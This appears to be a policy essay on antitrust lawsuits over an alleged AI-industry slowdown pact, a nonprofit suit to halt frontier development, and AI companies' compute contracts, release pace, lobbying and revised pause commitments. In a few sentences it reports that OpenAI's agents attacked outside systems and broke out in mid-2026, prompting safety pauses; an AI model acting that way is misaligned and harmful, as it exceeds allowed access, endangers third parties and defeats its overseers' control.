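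Buist v. Anthropic relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The subscribers argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want an injunction and triple damages for paying subscribers nationwide. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

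### What the subscribers must show

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Two bakeries break this law if they agree to bake fewer loaves to keep bread expensive, but not if each decides on its own to bake fewer, even if one is copying the other. AI companies can likewise legally slow down if each decides to do so on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept this. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

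The subscribers must first show that there was an agreement. It needn't be written or secret, but similar behavior is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, and quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing there might be profitable but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead, because each company might have had its own reasons not to compete.

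The AI subscribers have more evidence, because rivals answered Amodei directly and on the same day. But each piece can be read in two ways.

| What happened in September | As a sign of an agreement | As a sign of separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei called for companies to slow down | He made his rivals an offer | He proposed a policy, partly to governments |
| Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | He accepted the offer | He shared an opinion; his only definite promise was to let evaluators in |
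| Musk wrote, "Dario is right" | He accepted too | He did not say what SpaceXAI would do |
| OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Rivals were already coordinating | They were discussing safety, which competitors may do |

Lehane's remark is probably the most useful to the subscribers, because it means rivals were in direct contact before the essay came out. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes steps to address safety issues, and companies could take those steps without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. If a judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers can demand records of those talks and find out whether anyone discussed the pace of development.

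Nobody named a rate or a start date, so the replies are weak evidence of a deal among competitors, which helps the defendants.

Conditional statements may be more dangerous for the companies. Courts that infer an agreement from behavior often ask whether each company would have acted that way on its own. In their July letter, the employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the subscribers cite this as an early sign of coordination. Hassabis had said he would back a pause if everyone else paused, and Favaro and Clark had written much the same about Anthropic. If all the companies slowed down at about the same time, a plaintiff could argue that by their own account they wouldn't have done so without an agreement. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's training delay suggest that they would have, because each company stopped some of its work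 without waiting for the others.

Even if the companies did agree, the agreement is illegal only if it unreasonably restrains competition. Judges condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. The subscribers argue that consumers lose when the main rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". The companies could answer that common safety standards make AI more trustworthy and so give customers a better product.

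AI companies would find it harder to argue simply that slower is safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, holding in effect that competitors can't justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful. A badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't buy it, so AI companies might not be able to distinguish their case by pointing to the danger their technology poses to people who never bought it.

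Finally, the subscribers have to show that they lost something or soon will. Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Each loses $1 a month, or $120 million a year for the whole group, and tripling brings the damages to $360 million. But the subscribers sued within a week of the essay, when hardly anyone could have lost anything yet. To prove a figure like 5 percent, they would need to show which models the companies would otherwise have released, and when.

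### The request for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his September essay. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between companies, or at least enabled them, and that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

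Stan explains that the subscribers treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof that the companies meant to go ahead regardless. This is harsh on Amodei, since a company that is unsure of the law should ask the government for permission. Altman's remark could also mean that he thought the planned work was already legal.

Amodei had asked for a waiver to cover conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

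The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. But a company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably ask for a law and, in case Congress doesn't pass one, for an antitrust exemption that would let companies arrange the slowdown themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also called the exemption request "a ruse", though they accepted that safety talks should take place and proposed a structure for them.

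In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes, while a rule from Congress might soon be out of date. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

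The experts disagreed about how far existing antitrust law lets safety justify cooperation between companies. Some thought the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety cooperation from an excuse to stop competing. One objected that this would invite agencies and courts to trade competition for other social benefits, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Given this disagreement, a company's lawyers will probably advise caution.

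Guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the department and the FTC were also updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs from suing. Because subscribers, not the government, brought the September case, this is a serious gap, and only Congress could fully close it.

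The lawyer Evan Miller argues that, even without an antitrust exemption, companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, a 1993 law lets companies that register a joint research project avoid triple damages. The law would suit joint research on monitoring AI agents much better than it would suit a promise by each company to hold back its own research.

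The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp discussed private safety standards in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), partly in response to Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who believes that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replied that enforcement under existing law comes only after the harm. If it were enough, he wrote, it would be hard to explain why so many organizations set standards in advance, for everything from buildings to electrical products. This is a good argument for common tests and safeguards but a weaker one for limiting the pace of AI development, since a building code specifies how to wire a house, not how many houses builders may put up in a year.

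### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court for nearly the opposite reason. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported.

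The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence among five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack by OpenAI's agents. The nonprofits then quote Altman's 2015 essay on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

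These quotations are awkward for the companies. Anthropic can hardly tell a judge that the danger is negligible when its chief executive puts it at one in four. Some of the statements are much better evidence than others. Altman wrote his essay before OpenAI existed, so the company could say he wasn't speaking for it. Anthropic can't say that about its own stock-market filing, in which it warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

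The warnings show that leaders knew about the danger, but not that their companies broke a law. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has also required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court allowed an organization to meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice it objected to, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. The judge could still decline the case on the grounds that legislators or regulators should decide whether to halt an industry.

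Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing the order, because people disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. An order that used Favaro and Clark's strict definition would not stop anything companies do now, while one that used a looser definition might forbid them to let AI agents write code for the next model.

### What leaders can still say

The subscribers want to penalize companies for agreeing to slow down, and the nonprofits want to penalize them for not slowing down. A company could in principle satisfy both by slowing down alone. All the companies could also slow down together under a law or a court order, because obeying the same order isn't an agreement between competitors. The subscribers told the court that they don't oppose companies asking for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between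 companies control its safety.

But most leaders have said they can't slow down alone for long. If the companies agreed among themselves to penalize whoever raced, as a way out of Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma, they would strengthen the subscribers' case. Settling with the nonprofits by jointly promising to slow down could also strengthen it. That leaves the government to impose a slowdown, and President Trump has said he won't.

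Both cases are at an early stage. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by November 13, and no defendant had responded. The subscribers' case was less than three months old in early December, and courts often take longer than that to decide whether an antitrust complaint can proceed.

The suits could affect what leaders say even before any judge rules. A cautious lawyer would probably tell a chief executive to describe only what the company will do regardless of its rivals, and to address any proposal for a joint slowdown to the government. Unconditional promises would be more useful to the public than another statement that "we all may need to slow down", but companies would find it harder to learn whether their rivals would join a pause. Leaders might also talk less about catastrophe, although companies that sell shares to the public must still disclose serious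 risks to investors.

Leaders were still making public statements in early December. Amodei's November essay mostly fits the cautious lawyer's advice, since he proposed a law and announced a delay that Anthropic had made alone. However, he had been asking for government powers since June, before anyone sued. Pachocki took a greater legal risk by proposing common limits based partly on perplexity, because such a limit would include the definite number that the September replies lacked. If rival companies adopted one without government backing, subscribers would have a much stronger case than they have now.

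## What the companies did while their leaders spoke of slowing

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have multiplied their computing power, released flagship models closer together and used AI to do more of their research. Most of the exceptions date from the second half of 2026. The subscribers suing over an alleged slowdown will eventually have to show that somebody slowed down, which would be hard given this record.

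### Compute and the contracts behind it

OpenAI has published more about its compute than its rivals have. Its data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a 17-fold increase in two years.

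In February 2023, OpenAI suggested a limit on compute growth that would have excluded compute used to serve customers. OpenAI gave more than half of its compute to research and training in 2024, then split its compute roughly evenly between that work and serving customers in 2025. If those shares held at each year's end, research and training used the equivalent of between 193,000 and 386,000 chips at the end of 2024 and about 870,000 at the end of 2025. The compute that the limit would roughly have covered therefore grew between 2.3-fold and 4.5-fold in a year. This did not break a promise, because the suggestion had no start date.

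Epoch AI's estimates for five companies at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are below.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

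The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which ads to show.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion or so that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

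Some of that money goes to Elon Musk. Epoch AI reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, mostly to use all of his Colossus 1 data center. Musk meanwhile expanded Colossus 2, which by November 2026 was the largest known AI data center, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects to have a site more than twice that size by January 2028.

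Anthropic's contracts extend much further into the future. It disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in a November 2, 2026 filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. Anthropic can get out of some of this spending, since about $214 billion depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

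Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) that about half is due before the end of 2030 and some payments run to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than it would take in over a year at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

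That is about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not Anthropic is training anything. The contracts don't forbid a slowdown, since the company could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But it needs revenue to pay for them, and customers can leave for a rival's better model, so a long slowdown would be riskier for Anthropic now than in 2023. Investors seem unlikely to force a slowdown. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

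### Faster releases and more automated research

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 29 months later in August 2025, and GPT-6 13 months after that, in September 2026. Google's intervals between major versions of Gemini have shrunk more gradually, from about twelve months to ten. xAI was testing Grok 4.5 privately in June 2026, and Musk was planning frequent releases, according to the Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. By August 20, Grok 4.6 had tied with Claude Opus 5 on an index of how well models act as agents (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026).

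Capability scores are a better guide to the pace of progress than version numbers, which are partly marketing and don't show that OpenAI released its first reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the top score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. That trend doesn't dip after any of the leaders' statements made before mid-2026.

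The companies report automation in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 80 percent of its merged code by June 2026. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by August. In October, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't continue for long, and the measure, like agent-workdays, tracks use rather than results, but such rapid growth is the opposite of treading carefully near automated research.

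### The weeks after September 12

Once Amodei had called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had agreed, outsiders could watch whether the companies changed course from that date. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

By November 17, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models, and Epoch AI had tested them on its own work, according to a report listed in *Our latest work*. Meta was promoting Muse, a personal agent. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

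| Company | September 12 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2, then delayed pretraining its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models for less than a week, then released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Announced Gemini 4 Argon less than three weeks after Amodei's essay |
| Meta | Promoted Muse |
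| xAI | Worked on Grok 4.8, which it had not released by November 10 |

The delay to Grok 4.8 probably wasn't due to caution. On September 14, two days after writing "Dario is right", Musk said on X that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that it would be Grok 5. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克放话* (2026), also reported that he had expected Grok 4.8 to finish training that week.

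On November 10, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He forecast that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, as the International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). A leader can want everyone to slow down and still compete until they do, but Musk forecast rapid progress without attaching any condition about safety.

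The releases are weaker evidence than they look because a company trains and tests a flagship model for months. One that came out in November was probably well under way before September 12. The work a company starts next is more informative, and Anthropic differed here by delaying a training run.

### Money in Washington

Meta, whose leader has said the least about slowing down, spends the most on lobbying. It spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $4.13 million in the same quarter. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again more than any other large technology company.

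Anthropic and OpenAI started much lower and have grown faster. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, more than four times what it spent a year earlier. By the end of June it had passed its 2025 total. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects the company lobbied on. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter.

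OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

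These sums are tiny compared with the spending on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, which would have covered less than half an hour of its compute spending in the third. A company could therefore lobby hard for or against a slowdown with little effect on its budget.

Larger sums have gone to elections. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay independent of candidates, and dark-money groups don't disclose their donors.

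*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces how AI money went to two opposing political networks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors funded Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation, was formed months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

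The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. They then mostly withdrew, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees attributed this to the public's dislike of AI and data centers. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

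Brockman's role is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's statements. He co-wrote the 2023 post on limiting the growth of capability and the November 2026 proposal for a ceiling. In between, he helped fund the network that Public First was set up to oppose, and he and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports. OpenAI and Meta also opposed regulation by individual states, arguing that a patchwork of laws would be difficult to comply with. The companies could object to a patchwork and still want one strong federal law, but Trump has ruled out slowing down.

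### Anthropic rewrites its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained the firmest promise to stop that any of these companies had made. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer quoted early wording about having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The company could still delay development in some circumstances, mainly when it had a significant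 lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Risk reports give outsiders more to check. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth much.

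They have a point, because competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would set it back. Anthropic changed its promise openly, which is better than ignoring it, but people now have good reason to expect it could change the next one too.

### Three explanations

Why have the companies' acts lagged so far behind their leaders' words? Three common answers lead to different expectations.

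| Explanation | Conduct it predicts |
|---|---|
| Leaders mean it, but competition binds them | Companies keep up with rivals, drop promises they would have to keep alone, and support rules that bind everyone |
| The words serve marketing or favorable regulation | Companies talk of caution when it pays, resist rules that would cost them, and give up little |
| Leaders' views changed as evidence came in | Words and acts change soon after new evidence, and long-term plans follow |

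Competition explains Anthropic's record fairly well. The company dropped a promise it would have had to keep alone, citing its competitors as a reason. It has also lobbied on safety standards, funded a group that wants tighter rules, and asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

Pressure from rivals explains OpenAI's record less well. A leader who would slow down if rivals did should want rules that slow everyone, but Brockman paid for a campaign against such rules. He may have objected only to particular laws, and the money was his own, but the spending is still odd for someone who wants help slowing down.

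These companies also help create the competition they face. Anthropic's contracts are part of what OpenAI has to keep up with, and OpenAI's contracts put the same pressure on Anthropic. Each can truthfully say that it has to keep up, while making it harder for the other to slow down.

The second explanation fits Musk best. He signed a pause letter while founding an AI company, agreed with Amodei in three words, and was promoting Grok 5 two days later. It does worse with Meta. If talk of slowing were good for business, Zuckerberg ought to have used more of it, especially once the public had turned against the industry. (Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area.)

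The timing of Anthropic's statements makes its motives hard to judge. Amodei called for a slowdown while the company was preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for responsibility might have attracted investors or worried them. Anthropic announced the training delay only after the sale. Critics could say it kept bad news from buyers, while defenders could reply that the announcement came too late to help sell the shares. The waiting period Amodei wants is better evidence of the company's motives, since in November it would have affected mainly Anthropic.

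The third explanation fits the dates. In January 2026 Amodei called substantial slowing untenable. By September, when he called for slowing, AI was speeding up research and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. OpenAI's first safety pauses also came just after its agents had broken out. If leaders had been speaking only for effect, the companies would have had no particular reason to start acting that summer.

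New evidence can't explain everything, though. Altman wrote about the danger in 2015 and Hassabis talked about a pause in 2022, so both already believed before the summer's events that AI could be dangerous. At most, they learned that the danger was closer. In February, when its models were already improving fast, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause.

The companies' long-term plans do not yet reflect their leaders' talk of slowing. OpenAI still aims for an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's commitments went up slightly in the November after Amodei's essay. It may be too early to judge, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build and companies negotiate the contracts well in advance. New contracts in 2027 will be a better test. If leaders now believe they need more time, they should be signing smaller contracts or reserving part of the new capacity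 for safety research.

### What costly acts can show

An act that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement because an insincere leader is less likely to perform it. Suppose someone thinks a leader has a 50 percent chance of being sincere. If 90 percent of sincere leaders and 80 percent of insincere ones would call for slowing down, hearing the call raises that chance to only 53 percent. If 30 percent of sincere leaders and only 10 percent of insincere ones would delay a training run, seeing a delay raises it from 50 to 75 percent.

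These numbers are invented, and outsiders don't know the real value of the second one in each pair. Acts that also protect the business are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI had commercial reasons to secure its systems during its two-week pause. Anthropic delayed its run largely to protect the model's weights, which are among its most valuable assets, and a company with no wish to slow down might do the same to prevent theft.

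It is also uncertain how much holding back a model hurts the company, since staff can keep working on other models or better methods in the meantime. An act can also hurt the company while delaying dangerous AI by a few days at most. Such an act is decent evidence that the company's leaders are sincere, but it does little to show a slowdown.

By the same standard, the costliest thing any of these companies has done is sign contracts for compute. Anthropic's spending is a much larger costly signal than a six-week delay, and most of it points toward going faster. Yet even $900 billion of contracts is an ambiguous signal, because the same chips can train a stronger model, answer customers' questions or test whether the last model was safe. A company could resolve much of this ambiguity by publishing how much compute it devoted to each use every quarter.
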